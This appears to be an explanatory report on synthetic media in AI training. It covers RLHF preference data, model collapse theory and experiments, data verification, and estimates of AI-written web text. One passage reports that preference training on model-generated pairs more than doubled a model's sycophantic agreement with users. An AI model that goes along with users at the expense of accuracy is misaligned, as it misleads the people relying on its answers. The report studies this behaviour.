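# Synthetic media and the human feedback used to train AI models

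## How human judgement enters model training

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn from people in two ways. A developer first trains a model on an enormous amount of text, most of it scraped from the web, and then tunes it on people's judgements of its answers. Both methods took shape when people still wrote nearly everything on the web. The web now also carries synthetic media, meaning text, images, audio or video that a generative model made or largely rewrote, and the people who judge answers see it too. Its effect on later models depends on where human judgement enters training, and in what form.

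### Text that people left behind

The larger source is the pretraining corpus, the text on which a new model learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of a word) from the tokens before it. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026), a guide for researchers, describes this corpus as close to the whole web. Common Crawl, a nonprofit that regularly archives billions of pages, is one of the main suppliers. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a mix of roughly 6 trillion tokens, largely from crawled sources. Olmo 3 is a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, which published all the training data, something few developers do.

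The training corpus consists of text that people wrote for other purposes, such as arguing on forums or selling shoes. Nobody asked them whether their writing would be good for training a model. The corpus reflects their judgement only in that they thought the text worth writing.

A model trained only to predict text will continue a prompt but does not reliably answer questions. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives an example using the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Llama 3.1 405B Base, an untuned model from Meta, gave George W. Bush's name, then continued with text about the governor of Florida, an internet gambling law and plant breeders' rights. Tülu 3 405B, a model tuned from it, gave the name and the dates of his two terms, then stopped.

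### Feedback that people give on purpose

This tuning draws on explicit feedback. In a demonstration, an annotator (a person paid to write, label or judge data) writes the answer the model should give, and the model learns to imitate it. In a pairwise comparison, a rater (an annotator who judges model answers) sees two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. These choices are stored as preference data. Users also give feedback when they click a thumbs up or thumbs down under an answer, though some companies use this feedback only to compare models, not to train them.

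Comparisons are attractive because, as Lambert notes, telling a good answer from a bad one is far easier than writing a good one. But the choice is only relative, so the rater will still pick an answer even if both are wrong.

### From a rater's choice to a changed model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses these choices to change the model. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) describes the standard early method, which OpenAI used to make InstructGPT from GPT-3.

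OpenAI's researchers started with prompts, most of which customers had typed into the company's test page under a notice that OpenAI might train on them. Annotators made up others. About 40 contractors, whom OpenAI had picked with a screening test, wrote example answers, and the researchers tuned GPT-3 on about 13,000 prompts paired with these answers. The resulting model could produce passable candidate answers.

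Next, raters compared candidate answers to some 33,000 prompts, ranking between four and nine answers for each. A single ranking yields many pairwise comparisons, from 6 for four answers to 36 for nine. Raters disagreed with one another on 27% of comparisons, even before there was reason to worry about generated content in their surroundings.

The researchers then trained a reward model, a second model that gives any answer a score. It learned from the rankings through the Bradley–Terry model, a formula that turns the difference between two scores into the probability that a rater prefers one answer to the other. If answer A has score a and answer B has score b, then

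P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(b − a))

If A scores one point more than B, the probability is 1 / (1 + e^(−1)), which is about 1 / 1.37, or 73%. Equal scores give 50%, and a gap of two points gives 88%. The probability depends only on the gap, so adding ten points to every answer's score would not change it.

Training adjusts the scores to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible. In the earlier example with a one-point gap, if the rater chose A, as the scores predicted, the gap widens a little. If the rater chose B, the gap narrows, and the correction is nearly three times as strong. The formula doesn't account for the reason behind a choice, so a careful verdict, a guess and an answer copied from a chatbot all affect the scores in the same way. This is why label errors matter even when each one is small.

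No human took part in the last step. The model answered about 31,000 further prompts, the reward model scored the answers, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusted the model to produce answers with higher scores. A penalty kept the model close to its starting point, because a reward model's scores are unreliable for answers unlike those that raters saw.

Raters preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to those of the original GPT-3, which has 175 billion. Training on rankings from a few dozen people had affected the raters' preferences more than a hundredfold difference in size. A consistent distortion in the rankings would also have a large effect.

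Some developers now do without a reward model. In *Direct Preference Optimization*, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) showed how to tune a model directly on the same preference pairs. Their method raises the probability of each chosen answer and lowers that of the rejected one, relative to a frozen copy of the starting model. The ratio of the two models' probabilities for each answer replaces the reward model's score in the Bradley–Terry formula.

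### Synthetic data, chosen and unnoticed

Synthetic data is model output used as training data, and developers add much of it deliberately. InstructGPT learned its basic behaviour from about ten thousand examples, mostly written by people. Lambert reports that Tülu 3 used about a million, most of them synthetic, and he thinks stronger models now write better demonstrations than most people can supply at scale. Generating this data can take a lot of computing. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026) puts the generation of synthetic training data for Olmo 3 at about 4.9 million GPU hours. The costs that Ettinger and colleagues give imply that training the 32-billion-parameter thinking model took about 1.4 million GPU hours, though on faster chips.

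Such data need not make a model worse. *It's All Training* (2026) compared small models that differed only in their pretraining text, which was either entirely model-generated or taken from English Wikipedia or educational PDFs. The model trained on generated text scored 16 to 17 points higher on multiple-choice tests, even after the others had received extra tuning. The result may not carry over to large systems, because the models had only 600 million parameters and the generated corpus had instructions and answer formats written into it. Still, it makes it hard to argue that text is bad for training just because a model wrote it. Model collapse, the deterioration of successive models trained on earlier models' output, must depend on something more specific.

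Data that a developer selects can also have faults, but the developer can look for them. For 125,000 of the pairs in Olmo 3's preference data, a large model wrote every chosen answer, a very small model wrote every rejected one, and nobody judged the individual pairs. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that the 7-billion-parameter model's rate of sycophantic agreement (going along with a user at the expense of accuracy) more than doubled after the preference stage. Training on the 125,000 pairs alone produced more sycophantic agreement than training on pairs that another model, GPT-4.1, had judged. The researchers could make this comparison because the developer had recorded where each pair came from.

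Developers have no such record of generated text that enters their training data unnoticed. If somebody publishes a machine-written article without a label, a crawler can add it to the corpus like any other web page. The developer did not choose the model that wrote it and has not checked what it says. Even a frank disclosure may omit it. *What Carries Forward?* (2026), which examines what developers reveal about their data, lists web crawling and generating data with models as separate methods of acquisition, and the article would fall under crawling. Ettinger and colleagues call the crawled part of their corpus "natural data", which fairly describes what they wanted, but crawling cannot guarantee that all of it is natural.

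### Four routes into the training signal

Generated content can reach the training signal by four routes. Scraped text is the most direct because it enters at pretraining after passing only the developer's filters.

Model output also enters the data when a person hired to write a demonstration or compare two answers gives the task to a chatbot and submits the result, which the dataset records as human work. The developer then pays human rates for a model's work. Lambert estimates that a human preference judgement costs a dollar or more, and a model's less than a cent. His rule of thumb is that human preference data is noisy but not very biased, while a model's judgements are consistent and share the same biases. A developer who believes the labels are human will guard against noise and may miss the bias, which may be a greater loss than the money.

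Raters who do the work themselves and in good faith can also be misled. They may accept a wrong answer because it reads well or because a page they look up repeats the mistake. Training on these approvals teaches the reward model to score errors highly.

The remaining route is a change in raters' preferences, which involves no mistake. A rater who has read a lot of generated prose may come to like its style, or tire of it, and then choose differently from a year before. Lambert points out that reward models compress a rater's preferences into a single score and treat each judgement as independent, although people's preferences drift, possibly even during labelling.

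Whether a shift in taste counts as damage depends on what raters are for, which developers seldom specify. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, distinguishes three possible roles. Raters may extend the designers' own judgement to cases the designers have no time for. They may supply evidence, about facts or about what a community believes. Or they may hold some authority of their own, as representatives of the public. A false approval is plainly a failure if the rater was supplying evidence about facts. A change of taste is harder to judge, because if raters represent the public and the public's taste has changed, a reward model that follows them is working as intended. Raters who delegate their judgements to a chatbot look like a problem if they are meant to supply evidence or represent the public, because their independent judgement is lost. If they are meant to extend the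 designers' judgement, delegation might be harmless, provided the chatbot imitates the designers well.

Outsiders can study scraped text far more easily than the other routes, because anyone can download a public crawl and test samples. Preference data is mostly unavailable to them. According to Lambert, as of 2026 no open model had come with both fully open human preference data and an account of how its makers collected it, and the balance between human and machine judgements in the latest models was unknown.

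### Training with automatic checks

Some training hardly depends on raters. *OLMo-Detect* (2026) defines reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards as training in which a fixed rule replaces the learned reward model. If the model is asked for the sum of all prime numbers below 20, for example, a short program extracts its final answer and compares it with 77. For code, the program runs the model's solution against unit tests, which are inputs with known correct outputs. In the simplest version, the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, so neither fluent prose nor a rater's taste affects it.

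The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its model R1-Zero to reason using only rule-based rewards, which checked the accuracy and format of its answers, according to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024). But the model's output was hard to read and mixed languages. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that, for the released model, the company added a further stage of reinforcement learning to align it with human preferences. DeepSeek had also applied the automatic checks to a model already pretrained on scraped text. By Lambert's figures, reinforcement learning for R1 took 147,000 GPU hours, while pretraining the base model took 2.8 million. Later developers have used much more computing for reinforcement learning, but they too start from a pretrained model.

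A developer can also replace raters with a model that judges the answers. For OLMo 2, the predecessor of Olmo 3, GPT-4o scored candidate answers on helpfulness, truthfulness, honesty and instruction following, and the scores decided which answer in each pair counted as chosen. This avoids the risk that a rater is misled or delegates the work to a model, but the developer is then openly delegating the judgement, and any biases the model has can affect the result. Lambert cites evidence that models tend to prefer their own answers to those of other models. Mathematics and code are less exposed to such biases when answers can be checked mechanically. Advice, explanation and most other writing have no such check, so developers still rely on raters or on models that stand in for them.

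## What happens when models are trained on the output of earlier models

A language model can write a web page that ends up in the pretraining corpus of the next model, which then writes more pages. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, a *Nature* paper that started much of the present debate, Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) asked what happens if this goes on for many generations. They distinguish early model collapse, in which a model loses information about the tails of the original data (the rare cases), from late model collapse, in which its output has narrowed so much that it bears little resemblance to the original data.

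### The OPT-125M experiment

The researchers fine-tuned (further trained) OPT-125M, a small language model from Meta with 125 million parameters, on WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia text. They cut the text into blocks of 64 tokens and used the fine-tuned model to generate the next 64 tokens after each block, which produced an artificial dataset as large as the original. They trained the next model on that dataset, used it to generate the dataset for the model after it, and repeated the process for nine generations.

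The researchers measured each model's perplexity on real Wikipedia text. Perplexity measures how unsure a model is about the next token. A score of 34 means the model is as unsure, on average, as if it were choosing among 34 equally likely tokens. OPT-125M scored 115 before tuning and 34 after tuning on the real text. Models trained only on generated text did 20 to 28 points worse, a serious loss, but they still predicted Wikipedia far better than the untuned model. When the researchers mixed a random 10% of the original data into each generation's training, performance fell only slightly.

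The decline is more obvious in the samples than in the scores. Given a prompt about medieval church towers, the ninth-generation model produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. Over the generations, the models produced more and more text to which the first model would have assigned a high probability, but also a growing number of odd sequences that it would never have produced. The text was also full of repeated phrases, so the researchers tested whether repetition was causing the decline. When they penalised it, the models performed worse and perplexity doubled.

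The experiment differs greatly from how developers build a large model. OPT-125M is tiny, and the researchers fine-tuned a pretrained model in each generation because they judged that training from scratch would emit too much carbon. In the condition with the large losses, they also discarded all the real training text after the first round, and much of the later argument is about that choice.

### Why rare cases vanish first

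Shumailov and colleagues name three sources of error that build up over generations. The main one, statistical approximation error, arises because a finite sample never represents its source perfectly. Functional expressivity error arises when a model cannot represent the data at all, such as when someone fits a single bell curve to data with two peaks. On its own, this error distorts the data only in the first generation, since later models can represent whatever the first one produced. Functional approximation error comes from the learning procedure, which may not find the best fit even with unlimited data.

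Sampling error alone can make rare cases disappear. *RAG Collapse* (2026) illustrates this with a fair die. If ten rolls include no 2 and someone reweights the die to match them, the new die can never show a 2. The chance of getting no 2 in ten rolls is (5/6)^10, or about 16%, and the chance of missing at least one of the six faces is about 73%.

The same thing happens in larger samples, but only to rarer outcomes. An outcome with a probability of 1 in 1,000 has about a 37% chance of being absent from 1,000 draws, while an outcome with a probability of 1 in 10 will almost certainly appear. In a million draws, the 1-in-1,000 outcome will almost certainly appear too, but a one-in-a-million outcome has the same 37% chance of being absent. The frequencies of common outcomes also drift, but they start far from zero and may rise again in a later generation. An outcome whose frequency reaches zero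 cannot return if each model is trained only on its predecessor's output.

In language, the rare cases include unusual phrasings and obscure facts. Shumailov and colleagues point out that low-probability events often matter most to marginalised groups. They generated text with beam search, which keeps the most probable continuations and drops the rest, and this probably sped up the loss of rare cases.

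### A bell curve fitted a hundred times

A bell curve shows the process clearly because only two numbers define it, its mean and its variance (the square of its standard deviation). The first curve has mean 0 and variance 1. We draw 100 numbers from it and compute their mean and variance, using the unbiased estimator for the variance, which divides the sum of squared deviations by 99 instead of 100 so that the result is right on average. These two figures define the next curve. We draw 100 numbers from that one, discard the old ones, and continue for 100 generations. *Context Collapse* (Ott, 2025), a master's thesis at the Technical University of Munich, gives the formulas for this process.

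The mean drifts from one generation to the next. The average of 100 numbers typically misses the true mean by a tenth of a standard deviation, which adds 1/100 to the variance of the mean's position. Each error is equally likely to be in either direction, and nothing corrects the earlier ones. After 100 generations the added variance is 100 × 1/100 = 1, so the mean has moved by about one original standard deviation. If the data were heights with a standard deviation of 7 centimetres, the model's average height would be off by about 7 centimetres.

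The variance usually shrinks, even though the estimator is unbiased. Each generation multiplies the variance by a random factor that averages exactly 1, but a rise of 10% followed by a fall of 10% leaves 99% of the starting value, and these small losses accumulate. With 100 draws per generation, the logarithm of the factor averages about −0.0101. Over 100 generations that comes to −1.01, and e^(−1.01) is about 0.36, so a typical run ends with about 36% of the original variance. If the mean had not moved, about 0.1% of the final generation's output would fall more than two original standard deviations from the centre, compared with 4.6% for the original.

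About two-thirds of runs end with between 9% and 150% of the original variance, but the average over all runs is still 100%, because a few very wide curves offset the many narrow ones.

Shumailov and colleagues proved that if this process repeats forever, the variance falls to zero with certainty, while the expected distance from the original curve grows without limit. Ott shows that in any single run the distance settles at some finite value, because a curve that has become very narrow can hardly move. The average over runs still grows without limit because increasingly rare runs end up very far from the original. Ott also shows that increasing the sample size over the generations helps only if it increases fast enough. The variance still falls to zero if the sample size rises in proportion to the generation number, but may not if it rises with the square of that number.

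### Keeping the old data

In the bell-curve example and the main OPT-125M condition, new synthetic data displaced the old data, a design researchers call "replace". In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) compared it with "accumulate", in which each generation's output is added to all the earlier data, including the original real data. They consider "accumulate" closer to practice. Meta, for example, trained successive Llama models on 1.4 trillion, 2 trillion and 15 trillion tokens, and the later datasets presumably contained both human and machine text.

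They worked out the difference for linear regression, in which a model predicts a number from a weighted sum of inputs. Suppose there are d inputs, each generation adds T examples, and the noise in the outputs has variance σ². The first model, trained on real data only, has an expected error of

E = σ²d / (T − d − 1)

An earlier result by Dohmatob and colleagues had shown that under replacement the error after n generations is n × E. If data accumulate, it is

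(1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²) × E

This sum never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.645, however many generations follow, because the data already in the training set dilutes each new batch. The batch added in generation i makes up a fraction 1/i of the training set, so its fresh noise shifts the model by only 1/i as much, and squaring the shift gives 1/i².

The accumulated set is also larger, which might explain the benefit by itself. To check, the researchers considered a design that discards the old data but generates enough synthetic data each time to match the size of the accumulated set. The error then grows roughly as the logarithm of n, more slowly than before but still without limit.

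| Generation | Replace | Replace, with growing synthetic sets | Accumulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 10 | about 2.9 | 1.55 |
| 100 | 100 | about 5.2 | 1.63 |

*Expected error as a multiple of the first model's error.*

By the hundredth generation, real data make up 1% of the accumulated set, yet the error has risen by less than two-thirds. In the original proof, the inputs were the same in every generation. Ott extended it to new inputs each generation, which is closer to what happens when users keep asking new questions, and the error remained bounded.

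Gerstgrasser and colleagues found the same pattern in neural networks. They trained language models of 9 to 125 million parameters from scratch on TinyStories, a set of simple children's stories, then used each model's stories to train the next generation. For every model size they tried, test error rose under replacement and stayed level or fell under accumulation. The rise under replacement was faster when the models sampled at a low temperature, which makes them favour likely words. A model that generates the shapes of drug molecules also held steady for eight generations when data accumulated.

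The image results were less reassuring, because a small face generator's error rose even under accumulation, though much more slowly than under replacement. Generated faces still varied in major features such as gender, but details such as glasses disappeared. So accumulation can protect average quality without fully protecting rare features. The language experiment used TinyStories, whose "real" stories came from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. It therefore tests whether a chain of models stays faithful to its starting corpus, but cannot show what is lost when that corpus is human writing.

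### When a small synthetic share stops further gains

Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024) reached a much more pessimistic conclusion in *Strong Model Collapse*, which people often summarize as saying that as little as 1% synthetic data can cause collapse. They also studied linear regression, but with a single round of training on a mixture of real and synthetic data. They asked whether the error on real data keeps falling as the training set grows, as scaling laws lead developers to expect.

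Their answer rests on some strong assumptions. The synthetic examples come from a rule that differs from the true one by a fixed amount, which they call c², and this gap does not close as more data arrive. The synthetic share p also stays constant while the total number of examples n grows without limit. When n is much larger than the number of inputs d, the error is then approximately

σ²d/n + p²c²

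The first term is the ordinary error from limited data, and it shrinks as n grows. The second term doesn't contain n, so more data can't reduce the total error below it.

How much data it takes for a developer to notice the floor depends on the synthetic share. With 100 inputs, a noise variance of 1, and synthetic data that the researchers class as very low quality (c² = 1), a 1% synthetic share puts the floor at 0.0001. At 10,000 examples the ordinary error is 0.01, a hundred times larger, so the contamination is practically invisible. The two terms become equal only at about a million examples. A 10% share puts the floor at 0.01, which equals the ordinary error at 10,000 examples. The 1% result therefore concerns the limit of scaling, and it doesn't mean that a model trained on 1% generated text will be noticeably bad.

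Giving synthetic examples less weight in training lowers the error floor but does not remove it unless the weight goes to zero. In the theory, poor synthetic data harm larger models more, though this can reverse once a model is very large relative to its training set.

The experiments only partly support the theory. On MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, Dohmatob and colleagues saw progress slow and then level off as the synthetic share rose. With GPT-2 models trained on children's stories, synthetic data delayed the gains from more data. The researchers expected these gains to stop eventually, or at least become very small, but did not observe a plateau.

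This result is compatible with the accumulation result. After 100 generations of accumulation, the training set is 100 times its original size and the error is 1.63 times its starting value. Had all that data been real, the error would have fallen to a hundredth of its starting value or less. In this setting, accumulation prevents collapse, but the added synthetic data do not improve the model. The outcome is better than that of a collapsing chain of models, but worse than that of training on a corpus of the same size written by people.

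The fixed gap c² is the assumption most open to doubt for real language models. A developer can choose a better generator or give it sources to work from, and either may narrow the gap. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025), a large study, found that synthetic data did not necessarily worsen performance. Mixing rephrased web text with natural text helped, while textbook-style generated text often hurt, even alongside a large proportion of natural data. A theory with one number for quality captures this difference only crudely. But the study covers a single round of training, so it cannot rule out slow losses over many rounds.

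Researchers also disagree on how much human data is enough. *How Bad is Training on Synthetic Data?* (2024) proves, for a simple statistical model of language, that training on purely synthetic data always leads to collapse, and that developers who mix real and synthetic data must carefully limit the synthetic amount. *Preventing Model Collapse* (2026) concludes from earlier work that adding a small, fixed share of real data is not enough, and treats the amount required as an open question. The slight loss that Shumailov and colleagues saw with 10% real data is encouraging, but it comes from nine generations of one small model.

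### Eight meanings of collapse

Part of the disagreement is over what "model collapse" means. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, reviewed 28 papers by hand and found eight definitions of the term. Some papers used more than one without notice. The researchers group the definitions into three families.

| What gets worse | What counts as collapse |
|---|---|
| Average error on real data | A catastrophic rise; any rise at all; a rise without limit over the generations |
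| The range of the model's output | Variance shrinks towards zero; whole types of real data disappear or blur together; rare cases disappear; the model produces things with no basis in the real data |
| The value of more data | The scaling law changes, so that extra data helps less than real data would |

Alemohammad and colleagues (2023) repeatedly trained StyleGAN2, an image generator, on faces that included its own output. A standard measure of the distance between generated and real images doubled by the fifth generation and then levelled off. The team called this collapse because the images had become worse than those of a model trained on real data alone. Gerstgrasser and colleagues interpreted the same curve as showing that collapse had been avoided, because the error had stopped growing. Both descriptions are accurate, but someone who wants to use the image generator will probably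 care more that the error doubled than that it stopped growing.

The OPT-125M experiment can be examined in the same way. From the curves in its 2023 preprint, Schaeffer and colleagues found that perplexity rose at first, then fell back to a plateau 12.5% to 50% above the first model's. In their view, the error did not grow without limit and the rare cases did not disappear. Text did appear that the original model would never have produced, but this counts as collapse only under the last definition in the output family. They also attribute the growing distance in the bell-curve theorem to the wandering mean, although the paper had introduced collapse as a loss of tails. The tails do vanish, but that is a separate effect.

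A bare claim of collapse also leaves out how fast it happens. If a chain of models resamples a list of outcomes, like the faces of the die, the expected number of generations before only one outcome remains grows with the sample size. Schaeffer and colleagues calculate that with web-sized corpora, developers could train trillions of models before noticing the onset of total collapse. Rare items can disappear much sooner, because an item that appears once in a corpus has roughly a 37% chance of dropping out at the first resampling, whether the corpus holds a thousand items or a trillion.

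The paper argues that fears of useless future models rest mostly on the replace design, which is unrealistic because nobody deletes the web after training a model. Two of its four authors also worked on the accumulation study, so it is not neutral, but it criticises optimistic results too. Some proofs of stability assume that each new model starts from its predecessor's parameters, which the authors say no leading developer does. The paper also discusses a more realistic design, in which data accumulate but each model trains on a sample of the pool. Error seems to stabilise in this design, though when the paper was written no one had proved that it must. The authors predict that average error will not explode, that rare data will be lost to an unknown extent, and that scaling laws may change. The evidence supports this forecast better than it supports either the alarm or a claim that the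 problem has gone away.

### Checking synthetic data before reuse

In the cases described so far, each model learned from its predecessor's unfiltered output. Developers who deliberately generate training data usually select which outputs to keep, and this changes the outcome. Selection, like pairwise comparison in RLHF, relies on outputs being easier to judge than to write.

*Beyond Model Collapse* (Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues, 2024) shows that a weak model can often produce a right answer among several candidates but fail to pick it out. The researchers trained a model to compute the eigenvalues of small matrices, a task in which a program can check every answer. The model's first choice was right to within 1% on 20.2% of problems. When it kept 50 candidate answers for each problem, at least one was right on 60.4%. But when the model picked the candidate it considered most probable, accuracy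 was 19.2%, slightly lower than without the extra candidates.

The theory in the same paper gives the conditions under which an imperfect checker is good enough. Each example has one of two labels, and a proportion p of the synthetic labels is wrong. The checker keeps a correct label with probability φ and a wrong one with probability ψ. With unlimited data, training succeeds as long as p is below

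p* = 1 / (1 + ψ/φ)

The breakdown point is where correct and wrong labels are equally common among the examples that survive the check. Without a check, every label is kept, and training fails once more than half are wrong. A checker that keeps 90% of correct labels and 30% of wrong ones raises that limit to 75%. If 60 labels in 100 are wrong, it keeps 36 of the 40 correct labels and 18 of the 60 wrong ones, so two-thirds of the remaining labels are correct. In the idealised theory, accuracy jumps from 0% to 100% at the breakdown point. With finite data, the change is more gradual. The theory also assumes that the checker's decisions on different examples are independent, so it does not cover a checker that misses whole groups of related errors.

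In a messier test using news summaries, models trained on unselected summaries from Llama-2 did worse than Llama-2 itself, even with more data. Models trained on selected summaries could do better than Llama-2, even when the selection was imperfect. Llama-3 was worse than Llama-2 at selecting Llama-2's summaries, though it is the stronger model. Being good at a task evidently doesn't guarantee being good at spotting another model's mistakes in it.

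Later experiments suggest the same. *Statistical Analysis of Synthetic Data with Verification* (2026) cites studies in which training on a checked subset of synthetic data worked much better than training on unchecked data, and in some settings better than training on the full human-written dataset.

Checking synthetic data over repeated rounds of training can prevent collapse but still leave the model with a lasting bias. In *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025) studied linear regression in which an outside checker, either a person or a better model, filters the data in every round. The model improves at first because the checker supplies information that the model lacked. In the long run, its estimates converge on what the researchers call the checker's "knowledge center", so the model ends up with the checker's errors. In their demonstration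 with handwritten digits, the digits were clear after 40 rounds of training with a checker but badly degraded after 40 rounds without one.

A checker with a narrow view can even cause the damage it is supposed to prevent. *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse* (2026) analyses organisations that each judge synthetic data against their own records. A hospital that sees few cases of a disease might reject accurate synthetic cases as implausible, and the next model's training data would then contain even fewer. The paper's bound on a model's error grows the further the filtered data are from the full range of real data. People who post only the generated images they like are also checkers, but they select by taste rather than accuracy.

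The amount of data in each round also matters. *Spend Wisely* (2025) repeatedly trained models on their own solutions to mathematics problems, which a reward model had filtered. When every round used the same amount of data, performance rose and then declined despite the filter. When the amount grew from round to round, the gains lasted longer, though performance still declined somewhat after very long training.

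All these methods judge whether an example is good. A developer can instead use a detector to judge whether a person wrote it, and *From Collapse to Improvement* (2026) gives a formula for how much of the filtered text is human. Suppose a detector wrongly rejects 10% of human text and wrongly accepts 20% of generated text. If half the incoming text is human, the human share after filtering is 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.10), or 82%. If only a tenth is human, the share after filtering is just 33%. Filtering by origin therefore becomes less effective as the need for it grows, even if the detector's error rates stay the same. It also discards good synthetic examples along with bad ones.

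### Many models, one pool of data

Almost all of this work studies a single chain in which each model trains on the output of its own predecessor. On the web, many companies collect training data that includes output from one another's models. *What happens when generative AI models train recursively on each others' outputs?* (2025) found that earlier research had hardly examined the long-term effects of such exchanges. *Stability and Diversity of Networked Self-Consuming Generative Ecosystems* (2026) describes them as a network, with weights for how much each model trains on its own output and on that of every other model. The single chain is the special case in which all of each model's weight is on its own output. Estimating these weights for real systems would be difficult because few developers publish their training data.

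*Epidemiology of Model Collapse* (Wang, 2026) applies the mathematics of infectious disease to datasets and models, treating them as two populations whose members can be clean, contaminated or cleaned up. A contaminated model contaminates datasets when its generated text is added to them, and a contaminated dataset contaminates the models trained on it. Filtering cleans a dataset and retraining on clean data cleans a model, but both can be contaminated again.

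As with a disease, everything turns on a reproduction number, R0. Contamination dies out if R0 is below 1 and persists if it is above. For this model,

R0 = √[ (rate at which datasets become contaminated × rate at which models do) / (rate at which contaminated datasets leave that state × rate at which contaminated models do) ]

The leaving rates include both clean-up and the ordinary retirement of old datasets and models. With Wang's baseline monthly rates, R0 is √[(0.216 × 0.340) / (0.119 × 0.090)], or about 2.6. It is 1.1 in an optimistic scenario and 6.6 in a pessimistic one. Because the rates multiply, better filtering of datasets would also protect models, and enough filtering could bring R0 below 1 even if developers didn't change how they retrain models.

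The formula is correct for Wang's model, but most of the numbers in it are assumptions. The contamination rate for datasets comes from a trend through six estimates of how common AI text is online. The clean-up rate for datasets is roughly the share of generated text that detectors catch, about 85%, multiplied by the share of platforms assumed to use them, about 12%. Wang calls the calibration illustrative and does not claim to have measured R0 for the real world. When Wang varied the rates at random, R0 exceeded 1 in 98% of cases, but that figure depends on the ranges chosen, as does the finding that detection influences R0 more than any other factor.

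A deeper difficulty is where to draw the line between clean and contaminated datasets. In Wang's model, a dataset counts as contaminated once its synthetic share is high enough to measurably harm the models trained on it. Studies of mixing disagree about what that share is and whether one number could hold for all kinds of synthetic data. An R0 above 1 would mean that contamination persists, but it would give little indication of how bad the resulting models are.

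Wang also ran experiments with GPT-2. In 192 single-chain runs, quality fell as the contaminated share of the training data rose. The proportion of distinct two-word sequences, a measure of variety, fell from 0.68 to 0.38. Another 1,088 runs tested whether drawing on several models is safer than drawing on one, since different models might make different mistakes. When all the training data was generated, mixing sources improved perplexity by about 2 points, which barely reached statistical significance. When half was generated, the benefit disappeared. In these small models, the share of synthetic training data mattered far more than the number of models that generated it.

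## Machine-written text on the web and in pretraining corpora

Researchers choose how much of the training data is generated in collapse experiments, but they have to estimate the share of generated text on the web by sampling pages from an archive and running a detector on them. In 2022 Europol, the European Union's police agency, estimated that 90% of online content would be generated by 2026, according to Axios' *AI writing hasn't overwhelmed the web yet* (2025). Estimates published in 2026 range from 10% to 50%, and much of that spread comes from differences in what each team counted.

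### One English page in ten

For *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (2026), Bestvater, Smith and colleagues at the Pew Research Center randomly sampled 10,000 English-language pages from each of 49 Common Crawl snapshots taken between January 2021 and July 2026. Their detector, Open Pangram, scores a text from 0 (fully human) to 1 (fully generated). They counted every page that scored at least 0.2, which includes human drafts that a chatbot substantially edited as well as pages that it wrote outright. In the July 2026 sample, 10% of pages met this threshold.

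A crawl mixes new pages with old ones, and a page last edited in 2015 can't contain chatbot prose. Pew Research Center used the publication dates in some pages' code to pick out those published after ChatGPT's release on 30 November 2022. In the July 2026 crawl, 35% of these pages showed signs of AI authorship. But only 10% to 15% of pages have a date, and Pew warns in its methodology notes that they are not a random subset. For example, pages on blogs and news sites are more likely to have a date than a plumber's home page.

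The two figures are compatible if about 26% of the crawled pages are newer than ChatGPT. If the detector flags 35% of those pages and 1% of older ones, it flags about 10% overall (0.26 × 35% + 0.74 × 1%). Pew did not measure the share of newer pages, and the result would change if undated pages differ from dated ones.

In the 2026 samples, the detector flagged 9.4% of .com pages, 4.6% of .org pages, 1.0% of .edu pages and 0.8% of .gov pages. The .gov figure comes from only 669 pages, about five of which were flagged.

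### Correcting for the detector's mistakes

A detector flags some human pages and misses some generated ones, so the flagged share is not the true share. If p is the true share, s the detector's sensitivity (the proportion of generated pages it catches) and f its false positive rate, then

flagged share = p × s + (1 − p) × f

and therefore

p = (flagged share − f) / (s − f)

Open Pangram flagged about 1% of pages from 2021 and 2022, when the web contained almost no generated text, so 1% is a reasonable value for f. If we assume a sensitivity of 95%, Pew's 10% becomes 0.09 / 0.94, or about 9.6%. In a sample of 10,000 pages, that would mean 957 generated pages, of which the detector catches 909 and misses 48. It also wrongly flags 90 of the 9,043 human pages. These errors nearly cancel, so the total flagged, about 1,000, is close to the number of generated pages.

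The 95% sensitivity is an assumption and may be too high. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) tested Open Pangram on RAID, a public benchmark of generated text, and it caught only 72% of the fully generated English samples. At that sensitivity, Pew's 10% becomes 12.7%. The 72% may not apply to Pew's count either, because RAID consists largely of text from 2023-era models and the researchers set the detector's threshold differently from Pew. Perfect sensitivity would lower the estimate only to 9.1%, so this correction leaves it between about 9% and 13%.

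The false positive rate matters more where generated text is rare. Before ChatGPT, the detector flagged only about 0.5% of .edu pages, so subtracting 1% from the .edu figure, which would leave almost nothing, is probably too large a correction. Using a separate rate for each kind of page is safer than using one for the whole web.

### A higher estimate from the same archive

Visokay and colleagues included such corrections in their estimates. They sampled 5.1 million pages in all languages from 71 Common Crawl snapshots between January 2019 and August 2026. They estimated that 24% of pages in the August 2026 crawl contained generated or AI-edited text. For English-only pages, the estimate was 32.8%, more than three times what Pew had found a month earlier in the same archive with the same detector.

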